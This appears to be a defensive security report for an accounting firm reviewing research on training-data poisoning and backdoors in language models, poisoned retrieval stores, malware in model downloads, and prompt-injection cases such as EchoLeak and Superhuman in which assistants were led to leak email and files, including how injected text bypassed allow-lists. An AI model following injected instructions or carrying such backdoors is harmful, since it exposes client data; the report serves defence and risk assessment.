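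The backdoor also worked unevenly. If every attempt with the rare string had the same independent 1.8% chance of success, 32 attempts would produce at least one success on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered in certain prompts and training runs. Across the three runs, the figure ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

Hu and colleagues suggest that declarations work better because later training replaces patterns of response but not what the model has learned as fact. This makes poison harder to filter out, since a declaration has no chat format for a filter to recognise. The path trigger worked equally well on paths that did not appear in the poisoned data, so a defender could not simply block a list of known triggers.

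Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. At 4 billion weights, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks and the clean model averaged 58.3%. On a standard set of command-line tasks, the poisoned models never issued the malicious command after later training. On the rare-string test prompts without the trigger, they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester would need at least 5,000 such prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once, and would also have to recognise it as malicious.

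### Why 250 documents were enough in one study and not in the other

Poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens took about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poisoned data with the rare string and the 4-billion-weight model, using one training run for each amount.

| Poisoned documents | Share of training data | Worked at least once in 32 attempts |
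|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

The 1.4% corresponds to about 14 of the 1,000 test prompts, and the single-attempt rate was 0.07%. The backdoor was real, because the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. The difference between the results for 2,500 and 50,000 documents is probably noise, because fewer documents should not work better. In five further runs covering all three model sizes, 250 documents produced no successes.

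The studies are compatible because they measured different things. Souly and colleagues planted a simple behaviour and tested for it before any further training. The agents had to produce one particular command after three further stages of training, in a chat format that was absent from the poisoned data. The experiments don't show whether the more complex behaviour or the later training did more to weaken the attack.

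It is also unclear whether a harder backdoor needs a larger but still constant number of documents. With 50,000 documents, the attack reached 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in the 4-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion. This suggests that dilution matters for harder backdoors, but each figure comes from a single run, and the runs at 0.1% varied widely.

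The firm should not record 250 in its risk register as the number of poisoned documents needed to make its assistant leak a client file, because that number was only shown to be enough to make an unfinished model write gibberish.

### General damage without a trigger

Poisoned data can also make a model slightly worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies how this damage grows with the poison rate *ε*, the share of training tokens that are poisoned.

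The simplest theory treats the model's error, or loss, as a smooth bowl, with clean training ending at the bottom. A little poison moves the weights away from the bottom by a distance proportional to *ε*, say *kε*. Near the bottom of a bowl the height rises with the square of the distance, so for some constant *c*:

extra loss ≈ ½ *c* (*kε*)² = ½ *ck*² *ε*²

Because the loss is flat at its minimum, the damage has no linear term in *ε* and grows roughly with *ε*². If this theory holds, a provider that removes 90% of the poisoned data reduces the damage a hundredfold.

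Halder and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights on different amounts of poison, *ε*, and measured the rise in perplexity on clean text. The rise roughly followed a power law, *Cεᵃ*, but the exponent *a* was generally not a whole number, and it changed during training and with model size. They proved that a smooth loss around a clean minimum allows only whole-number exponents, normally 2, so at least one assumption of this simple theory must fail for real models.

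The researchers propose that this happens partly because language data is "heavy-tailed", meaning that rare examples carry much of the information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples during training loses some of that information, but letting them through also gives poison more influence. In a simplified model that the researchers could solve exactly, balancing these two effects produced fractional exponents. For one setting of the tail, the exponent was 1 when data was plentiful and 0.5 when it was scarce relative to the model's size. With an exponent of 0.5, removing 90% of the poison reduces the damage only about threefold.

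The other reason is that training stops before it reaches the bottom of the bowl. Along some directions the bowl is almost flat, so the weights move slowly. Longer training brings them closer to where clean data would put them, but it also gives poison more time to push them along these flat directions. Suppose the remaining clean error shrinks with training time *T* as *T*^(−*β*) and the influence of the poison grows as *T*^*γ*. If training stops near the point where the two effects balance, then

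*a* = 2*β* / (*β* + *γ*)

For example, if *β* is twice *γ*, the exponent is 4/3, and removing 90% of the poison reduces the damage about 22-fold. Halder and colleagues present this link to language models as a hypothesis and have not tested the law at very low poison rates.

General damage is the lesser worry for the firm because it affects ordinary output, so the provider can measure it and has a commercial reason to fix it. It is also a poor warning sign of a backdoor. A poison rate of 0.00016% was enough to create a gibberish backdoor, and any general damage at that rate would probably be too small to notice.

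### From small experiments to a provider's model

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion weights. Frontier models, the most capable that providers offer, are far larger, and their makers do not publish full details of how they filter training data or train them.

Some evidence suggests that poisoning is a bigger problem for larger models. The number of documents needed for the gibberish backdoor stayed about the same as models grew more than twentyfold. In the agent experiments, the success rate with the path trigger and declarations rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but say they lack the training budget to confirm this.

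Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with a different kind of poison. Their documents favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and had no trigger. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the raw models' preference for the favoured company rose by about 19 percentage points at every size. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of this shift, while the largest, with 1.3 billion, kept less than 15%. One possible reason is that training data contains a lot of ordinary text about well-known companies, which could help later training correct a bias, but none about an invented rule linking a file path to a command. Nobody has tested this explanation. Neither trend can safely be extended to models a hundred times larger.

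Commercial training may also include steps that the experiments left out. Some developers add a stage of training on high-quality data between pretraining and fine-tuning, and its effect on backdoors is unknown. When developers keep their filters secret, attackers can't tune their text to get past them, but customers can't check that they work.

The chance that a trigger reaches the firm depends on the kind of trigger. A rare string has to arrive in something like a client's letter, but an attacker who can put text in a letter can try a prompt injection without having poisoned a model months or years earlier. The backdoor gives the attacker an advantage only if the firm's defences catch instructions but miss a meaningless string. An ordinary phrase is more worrying because the firm's own files would contain it. If someone tied a backdoor to the name of a common tax form, the firm might set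 it off every day, as would thousands of other firms. This makes discovery more likely but doesn't protect the first victims.

On this evidence, a harmful backdoor in a frontier model is possible, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely one is. An attack through a backdoor probably requires more skill and patience than the other ways of reaching the firm's data.

### Looking for real cases

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used the expired-domain attack. In two image datasets, they looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. One domain in the smaller dataset met both conditions, but its new owner was a speculator who served an advert in response to every request. They found no sign of an attack in either dataset.

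That search covered only images, one method and downloads up to August 2022, so it has little bearing on text, comments or anything planted since. In the later experiments, the researchers poisoned only their own training data, so those are not real cases either. A real case could also be hard to confirm, since the poison may read like an ordinary forum post.

### Questions for the provider

The firm can't inspect the training data itself, but it can ask the provider about each step an attacker would have to get past.

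- How do you treat comments and other text that a site's owner did not write? Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot new additions. A good answer says which of these the provider does.
- Do you check downloaded files against hashes from the dataset's publisher, and what do you do with files that fail?
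- Have you put harmless test poison through your own filters, and how much got through? The 0.13% estimate is for someone else's pipeline, and only the provider can produce the equivalent for its own.
- Who can add to the data you use after pretraining? A few dozen bad examples may be enough at that stage, so the answer should cover outside contractors as well as staff.
- Have you deliberately planted a backdoor in a model and then checked whether your later training removes it? The firm should ask about the model's size, the planted behaviour and whether the later training targeted it. Success against gibberish is weak evidence about an agent that can send email.
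- Can you trace which documents a given model learned from? Without such records, the provider would struggle to find the source of a backdoor or to work out which other models have it.
- If you find a backdoor, how soon will you tell customers, and can you move them to an unaffected model? The contract should include the answer, since the provider may be unable to remove the backdoor.

Some common reassurances deserve little weight, such as normal benchmark scores or a promise that poison could make up only a tiny percentage of the data. A provider's statement that it does safety training afterwards is useful only if test results support it.

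A provider may reasonably refuse to describe its filters in public, since attackers could use the details. It can still describe them under a confidentiality agreement or let an outside evaluator check them. If it will do neither, the firm should assume the model might contain a backdoor and strictly limit what the assistant may do.

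## Keeping poison out of your own training data, document stores and model files

The firm can't clean the data behind a hosted model, but it decides which past cases train its classifier, which client files its assistant searches, and which open models it downloads. The same six steps protect all three, though each step leaves some risk.

| Step | What it stops or limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
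| Record where each item came from, who added it and when | Lets the firm find and remove everything from a bad source | Poison that nobody has noticed |
| Restrict who can add or change items | Planting by outsiders and most staff | An authorised insider, and documents the firm has to accept from clients |
| Fix each approved version with a cryptographic hash | Later tampering | Poison that was there at approval, and code that a program downloads when it runs |
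| Screen new items | Known malware, strange strings, obvious mislabelling | Poison that reads like ordinary text |
| Compare results with a clean baseline | Broad changes in behaviour | A backdoor whose trigger is not in the test cases |
| Keep an earlier version to return to | Long disruption after a discovery | Poison older than the saved version, and emails already sent |

The firm has to make the record first, because it can't easily reconstruct it later. It should keep the list of hashes where the people who edit the data can't access it. Otherwise, whoever alters a file can also replace its hash.

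### Fine-tuning poison that survives filtering

Screening can work very well against crude poison. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on training examples with an odd trigger word. One filter looked for unusual word frequencies, and the other used a language model to judge each example. Both caught every poisoned example.

The researchers then made poisoned data that the same filters missed. They told a "teacher" model to admire a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer general-purpose prompts concisely. They deleted any answer that referred to the target or that a judge model rated as even slightly favourable to it. The remaining answers looked like examples for training a model to be brief, such as "A software intermediary" in response to "Explain what an API is."

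Models fine-tuned on these answers nevertheless picked up the teacher's preference. The researchers measured this with 50 questions of the form "Name your favourite ...", counting how often a model named the target. Models trained on clean answers almost never did. The attack worked even when Google's Gemma 3 wrote the answers and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 learned from them, with these results:

| Treatment of the poisoned data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
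|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random, for comparison | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| Filter by word frequency, using a clean copy as reference | 80% | 88% | 20% | 52% |
| Filter with a judge model that knows the attack and target | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% |
| Have another model reword every answer | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% |

None of these filters flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones. Four other methods converted each example to numbers and looked for suspicious patterns. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the student, the attacks still succeeded 30% to 82% of the time after this filtering. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison, which a real defender would not have, stopped the Stalin attack, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time.

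Testing the finished model worked better, at least for the simple version of the attack. Asking the model directly about its preferences raised suspicion in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned model. This was much less effective on a backdoored version, in which mentioning Reagan made the model favour Catholicism.

In the main experiments, the attacker controlled the whole training set, which most attackers could not do. The share of poisoned examples also mattered more than the number, with 2,000 among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This differs from the gibberish backdoor, where about 250 documents were enough at every model size. A reader commenting on the researchers' blog post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, offered a plausible explanation. Clean examples never contain a rare trigger, so they don't weaken a backdoor,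 but they do counteract a general preference.

The firm's own cases should therefore dilute this kind of poison. The attack was also much weaker when the prompts had only a few reasonable answers, and a case classifier chooses from a short list of categories. The researchers didn't test classifiers or other objectives, such as code quality. Still, buying thousands of model-written explanations would be riskier than using categories chosen by the firm's own accountants.

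### What a filter costs the attacker

If an attack needs *m* poisoned items to survive and a filter removes a fraction *r* of them, the attacker has to plant

*N* = *m* / (1 − *r*)

With *m* = 250 and *r* = 0.99, *N* is 25,000. If the firm has 10,000 genuine cases, an attacker would have to more than triple the training set, which someone would surely notice. But fine-tuning attacks have worked with about 50 examples, which lowers *N* to 5,000.

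The formula depends on the share of this attacker's poison that the filter catches, but a vendor's 99% catch rate was usually measured on other attackers' poison. The best filter caught only 5.8% of the poison from Phantom Transfer, and at that rate an attacker can get 250 items through by submitting 266. An attacker who can test texts on the filter in advance can submit only those that pass.

Filters also take staff time. A filter with a 5% false alarm rate would flag 500 of the 10,000 genuine cases, and an accountant would have to check them. Discarding them unread could remove the unusual cases that the classifier most needs.

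### Partition and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence with a proof that holds however well the poison is disguised. A hash of each training item determines which of *k* separate parts it joins. The firm would train one model on each part and use the models' most common answer.

Adding a poisoned item changes one part, so it can change at most one model's vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, then after *q* poisoned items the gap is at least

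*n*₁ − *n*₂ − 2*q*

The answer cannot change while this is above zero, so the vote tolerates any *q* below (*n*₁ − *n*₂)/2. For example, if 50 models split 46 to 4, the gap is 42 and the answer is safe against 20 added items. Even a unanimous vote tolerates slightly fewer than *k*/2 added items. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may join another.

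The proof applies to each input separately, including one with a trigger in it, and doesn't require the firm to know whether its data is clean. However, it covers only the data that the firm divided up. If all *k* models start from the same downloaded model, and it has a backdoor, they can all vote wrongly on the same input.

The price is accuracy, since each model learns from less data. To guarantee an answer against 50 added items, the firm would need at least 101 models, each trained on about 99 of its 10,000 cases. Levine and Feizi measured this cost on images:

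| Task | Models | Accuracy | Poisoned items tolerated by at least half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small photographs (50,000 images) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

On the photographs, adding more models reduced protection because the models disagreed more often. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) suggests estimating the maximum number of models by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs to learn the task. A model already trained on language should need fewer examples than one trained from scratch, so the firm should be able to use more models.

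Language models are harder to protect this way because they write one token at a time, and a changed token can change everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore also proves a weaker property, that poison can't produce one particular harmful output even if it changes the wording. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software tool calls into 500 parts and fine-tuned a small model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to cause a different valid tool call. The models' vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, against 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 for one model, although enough processors in parallel would remove the delay.

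The method protects free text much less. In another experiment with 20 models, the basic vote could guarantee on average only about the first six tokens of a response against a single changed example. The method could suit the firm's classifier, but it is no use for summaries of tax letters.

Voting can also protect against more poisoning than the proof guarantees. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a training set, far more than a vote among 20 models can provably tolerate, voting still cut the attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.7% in one of the worst cases.

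A related method ends with one model, so it avoids the delay. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) train a model on each supplier's data, have these models write new training answers using only what they agree on, and train a fresh model on those answers. One test used a task close to the firm's classifier, sorting requests by intent, and some of the training sets also contained harmful medical advice. The final model sorted 86% to 88% of requests correctly, up from 66% before training, and gave bad medical advice in at most 5% of responses, even when three of the four source models had learned it. All four had learned the sorting task from the same examples, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with independent suppliers. The method has no guarantee like the one for voting, and it fails if one attacker poses as several suppliers.

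### Poisoned document stores

Search software usually finds passages in a document store by converting the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A planted text must therefore be close enough to the question to be picked, and it must also lead the model to repeat its claims.

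*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which each planted text has two parts. The first only needs to repeat the expected question for the search to retrieve the text, and the second supports a false answer. With five planted texts per question in a store of 2.7 million, the model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time on one set of questions. The attacker could not see the store or query the model. An accounting firm's questions, such as what a client paid into a pension last year, are easy to guess.

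Later attacks need only one text. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five of them on eight models, using 100 questions from each of three public question sets. On GPT-5.5, success rates ranged from 29% to 91%, depending on the attack and the question set. The most effective attack on that model, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), presents the false answer as a recent correction. Tax files contain many genuine corrections, so a planted one would not look out of place.

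They also tried five defences on six of the models. The ranges below cover every combination of attack, model and question set.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 34–99% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the question before searching | 28–99% |
| InstructRAG | Tells the model to be sceptical of retrieved passages | 4–92% |
| TrustRAG | Removes passages that conflict with others or with the model's own knowledge | 17–87% |
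| AstuteRAG | Has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge | 4–86% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from separate groups of passages, then votes | 3–44% |

These rates are somewhat pessimistic, because an attack counted as successful whenever the wrong answer appeared in the response, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. But the defences could do worse on client files than on general knowledge, because a model has no knowledge of its own about a client's pension. Voting also needs several independent passages with the right figure, and the firm may have only one.

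*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that older attacks on document stores become unreliable when the software splits documents into short passages and a second program reorders the results, but it also describes an attack adapted to both steps. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences in which combined defences did better than single ones but still left some risk.

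A vendor may offer a filter that checks each passage before the model reads it. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, reviewed 21 published evaluations of such defences and found that 12 gave no false alarm rate for the setting in use. At least eight used poison that contained the target question word for word, which makes it easy to spot. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's own texts, the search still retrieved 93% of them, but the share that one filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. Filters can also block clean passages, and one stage of TrustRAG blocked 24% of them in their tests. The firm should ask a vendor for both error rates at the setting it will use, measured on poison that doesn't repeat the question.

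### Malware in a model download

A downloaded model is usually a folder of files, some of which may be programs. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a password-stealing program in one such folder on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The folder imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which finds and redacts personal information (The Hacker News, 2026). A firm trying to protect client data might well have looked for the genuine tool.

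The description was almost identical to OpenAI's, except that it told users to run a script. The script showed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public website. On Windows, that command installed the malware, which stole saved passwords, browser sessions and access keys. Any of these could have let the thief into the firm's client files. The folder topped the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the folder, 657 had names that followed one of two auto-generated patterns.

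This attack works even when the weights contain no poison, so the backdoor scanners described earlier would not detect it. A hash of the folder would not have helped much either, because the attacker could change the command on the other website without altering the folder.

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code as soon as a program opens the file. The safetensors format holds only numbers and descriptive text, so opening it should not run anything. But a safe format for the weights does not protect a user who runs a script from the same folder. HiddenLayer found six more folders with a similar malicious script, five of them with names that included GGUF, another format for storing weights.

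If the publisher has signed the files, the firm can check that nobody has altered them. It must get the publisher's public key from somewhere other than the download page, since an impostor can sign files too. A valid signature doesn't show that the model is free of backdoors.

The firm should download its classifier through the link on the publisher's own website, accept only safetensors weights, and refuse any code that comes with them. It should first open the files on a machine with no client data, saved passwords or internet connection. If someone has already run such code on Windows, HiddenLayer advises wiping the machine instead of trying to clean it, and changing every password and key stored on it.

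### The firm's classifier and file search

The firm's case system already records which accountant chose each category and when. One person can export the 10,000 closed cases, a second can approve them, and the firm can then hash the approved file. A filter for odd wording won't help much, because a falsified case may be a genuine letter with the wrong category.

A better check is for another accountant to sort a random sample without seeing the original categories. If 50 of the 10,000 are false, a sample of 600 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. One wrong category looks like an ordinary mistake, so the reviewer should also check whether the errors share a phrase or come from the same colleague.

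The firm can also train a test model on everyone's cases except one accountant's, then use it to sort that accountant's cases. Because the model wasn't trained on those cases, its categories will often differ from any false ones among them. Repeating this for each accountant gives a list of mismatches to review. The firm should keep the previous classifier and the exact data that trained it until the new one has passed these checks.

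The most useful restriction on the file search is to limit it to the file of the client in question. A false letter in one client's file then can't change an answer about another client. Tax rates and internal guidance should go in a separate collection that few people can edit, because a false note there could affect all 12,000 clients. The assistant should show the source and date of every figure, so an accountant can see when the figure for a pension contribution comes from a single letter that arrived yesterday.

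If the firm finds a false document, it should remove that document and everything derived from it, including any summary the assistant has filed. Restoring last month's store instead would also delete a month of genuine letters. The record for each summary therefore has to list the documents that went into it. Clients can still send false documents about themselves, so accountants still have to check important figures against bank statements and tax office records.

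## Limiting what hidden instructions can make an assistant disclose

A false document can make the firm's assistant give a wrong answer. A document containing hidden instructions can do more damage, because the assistant can also search client files and send email. The attacker needs no password, only a way to get text into something the assistant will read.

### Why there is no firm boundary between instructions and data

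Web developers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Suppose the firm's website has a search box for client names, and its software inserts the visitor's text directly into a database command. A visitor who types database code instead of a name can make the database run it. This attack is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language used for database commands. Developers prevent it with parameterised queries. They write the command in advance with a blank for the name, and the database engine treats anything in the blank as a name, even if it looks like code.

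The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in December 2025 that comparing the two is dangerous (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*). A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a fix for SQL injection can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Developers can label the text of a letter as data and train the model to prioritise the system prompt, but the labels are just more tokens, and the training only makes the model more likely to follow them.

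David C thinks there is a good chance that hidden instructions will never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. A firm that expects one may connect an assistant to sensitive tools and wait for a patch. David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer powers tricks into using its wide powers on their behalf. The firm should therefore ask what an attacker could do with direct control of the assistant's tools. If it can't tolerate the risk that remains after limiting those tools, the task may not suit a language model.

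### The three conditions for stealing client data

Willison identifies three conditions that together let an outsider steal data through an assistant:

- The assistant has access to private data, such as the 12,000 client files.
- It reads text that an outsider could have written, such as an incoming email.
- It can send data to somewhere the outsider can read it.

Removing the assistant's access to private data, its exposure to outside text, or its ability to send data out is enough to block this route. Without private data there is nothing to steal, and without outside text the attacker's instructions never arrive. An assistant that cannot send data out may still follow the instructions, but the data stays inside the firm.

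The planned assistant meets all three conditions. An accounting firm can hardly stop reading letters or using client files, so the easiest condition to remove is usually the assistant's ability to send data out. That ability is also easy to overlook, because an assistant can leak data without an email tool. Any request to a website can carry data in the web address, and software makes such requests when it loads an image or follows a link.

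The firm must also check combinations of systems. Suppose one assistant reads letters and files summaries, and another reads those summaries and sends email. Neither may seem to meet all three conditions, but a hidden instruction could pass from a letter into a summary and then to the second assistant. Stored memory creates the same problem. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes an attack from August 2026 that planted material in Copilot's persistent memory. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

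### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for Word, Outlook and other office programs, can search a user's email. In 2025 the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending the user an email. The user didn't have to open the email or click on anything. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack began when the user asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned. Copilot found the email while looking for an answer and followed the instructions in it.

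The attack could expose information from the user's earlier chats with Copilot. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that data from connected Microsoft 365 services was also at risk. The one-sentence official description classifies the flaw as command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, gives a publication date of 11 June 2025 and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

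Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw. It had already fixed the problem on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack got past three defences Copilot had at the time: a filter for prompt injections, a step that removed links from responses, and a list of approved web domains. It got past the list because a Microsoft service on it fetched the attacker's link on Copilot's behalf.

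### Cases from 2026

The case closest to the accounting firm's involved Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, hidden instructions in one message caused the assistant to send an outsider the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, as Willison (2026) reports in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*. Superhuman issued a fix, and Willison doesn't mention any real theft.

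Researchers also found new ways to get data out of Copilot. One, SearchLeak, could expose emails, calendar entries and files after a single click on a genuine microsoft.com link, according to The Next Web. Microsoft's 4 June advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), says that nobody exploited the flaw and that Microsoft has fully mitigated it. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but its standard severity score was only 6.5, so a firm that reads only about flaws scoring 7 or more would have missed it.

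Three more Copilot flaws, together called ReLeak, became public in December. After EchoLeak, Microsoft had tightened its rules on loading images, but those rules covered only the user's browser. Two of the new attacks sent data out through other Microsoft services, and the third used the tool in which Copilot runs code. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed all three between mid-September and mid-November and that the researchers found no evidence of real attacks.

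Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, had a similar experience. In 2025 researchers showed that an outsider could hide instructions in a public enquiry form and steal data when an employee later asked the company's AI agent about the enquiry. Salesforce responded with a list of trusted web addresses. In 2026 another team used the same kind of form and got around that list, exposing company names and deal sizes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* reports that the team told Salesforce in June and the company completed its fix on 18 August. The article mentions no real victims.

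In a demonstration against ChatGPT, Check Point researchers moved one user's Gmail data into another customer's account. The accounts' working environments could not contact each other, but both could leave notes on the same internal service. OpenAI has closed that path, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

In several of these cases the data left through a service that the defenders trusted. Superhuman's program was allowed to load images from a Google address, where anyone can create a form that stores what it receives. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a similar case in January involving Anthropic's Claude Cowork. The approved list included Anthropic's own address, so an attacker could have files uploaded to their own Anthropic account. Approving a company's domain does not control which of its customers can read the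 data sent there.

These reports show what skilled researchers could do, but not how often criminals try it. Google searched an archive of public web pages for prompt injections and found that most apparent examples were false alarms, such as articles about the subject. SecurityWeek reports that the real ones included pranks, attempts to influence search results and some malicious attacks. Only a small number tried to make an AI system send data, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025 (Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*). The search left out social media, and a public archive doesn't include what attackers send to a firm's private inbox.

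### How often attacks succeed

Some providers publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports they release with new models. The table combines results that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* with older ones from VentureBeat and from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The security company Gray Swan designed the benchmarks in every row except the second.

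| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong injections | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect injections | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injections | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Muse Spark | Indirect injections | – | 16.5% within 15 |
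| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injections | – | 20.0% within 15 |

Only the last four rows come from the same test. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol date from mid-2026, and both companies have released newer models since. Anthropic's November system card has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The firm should look up the figures for the exact model it plans to use.

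A low rate for one attempt can still mean a high risk over many. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attack has a *p* = 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* = 100 independent attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anthropic described a 1% success rate against its browser agent as a "meaningful risk".

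Real attempts, however, are not independent. At 4.7% per attempt, the formula predicts that 38% of attacks on Opus 4.5 would succeed within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. The formula overstates the danger from simple repetition, probably because some targets were easy to break while others withstood almost every attempt. An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. If a single email works 0.2% of the time, sending it to 1,000 firms would succeed at two on average.

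The attack success rate also depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but the same kind of attack often worked when the model operated a computer through its screen. Opus 4.8's rate was 0.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark but 7.03% in a coding environment against an attacker that adapted its methods. Additional safeguards reduced the coding figure to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat. A rate measured in coding is therefore a poor guide to the rate for an assistant that reads tax letters.

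The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the 3/*n* rule, the true attack success rate could still be up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. It could be higher in different ones, which attackers look for.

### What each defence costs

Training a model to resist injections takes almost no effort from the customer, since the provider does the work. The success rate of injections against Anthropic's models has fallen quickly, and some of its staff think they have largely solved the problem for Claude Code, its programming agent. An outside company made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios against agents running in "auto mode", in which software checks proposed actions instead of asking the user, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate is probably below 0.4%.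 If attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is closer to 72 and the upper limit is about 4%.

Willison would like to believe the claim but wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that auto mode could stop an ordinary-looking instruction to install a malicious program. Google's Adam Gavish (2026) similarly writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem one solves and then leaves behind. The firm should choose a resistant model but shouldn't give it more access because of a good score.

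Filters look for injections before the model reads the text. If a model follows 1% of injections and a filter independently misses 5%, 0.05% succeed, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds drops from 63% to about 5%. But filters generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them, since an attacker can keep rewording the text until it gets past both the filter and the model. David C warns especially against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Like the filters for poisoned data, injection filters also block some genuine letters.

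Human approval is often less safe than it sounds. In a study that Anthropic published, 1,053 paid software developers each worked through a session in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission request. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89%. The developers had been approving requests throughout the session, and Willison blames fatigue. Accountants might do better if requests were rare and clearly named the recipient and the attachment, but the study didn't test this.

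Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs for the task. David C recommends a simple version from Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose information it is processing. An assistant reading a client's email could then open only what that client is entitled to see. This limits the damage even if the model follows every hidden instruction, but it makes the assistant less useful.

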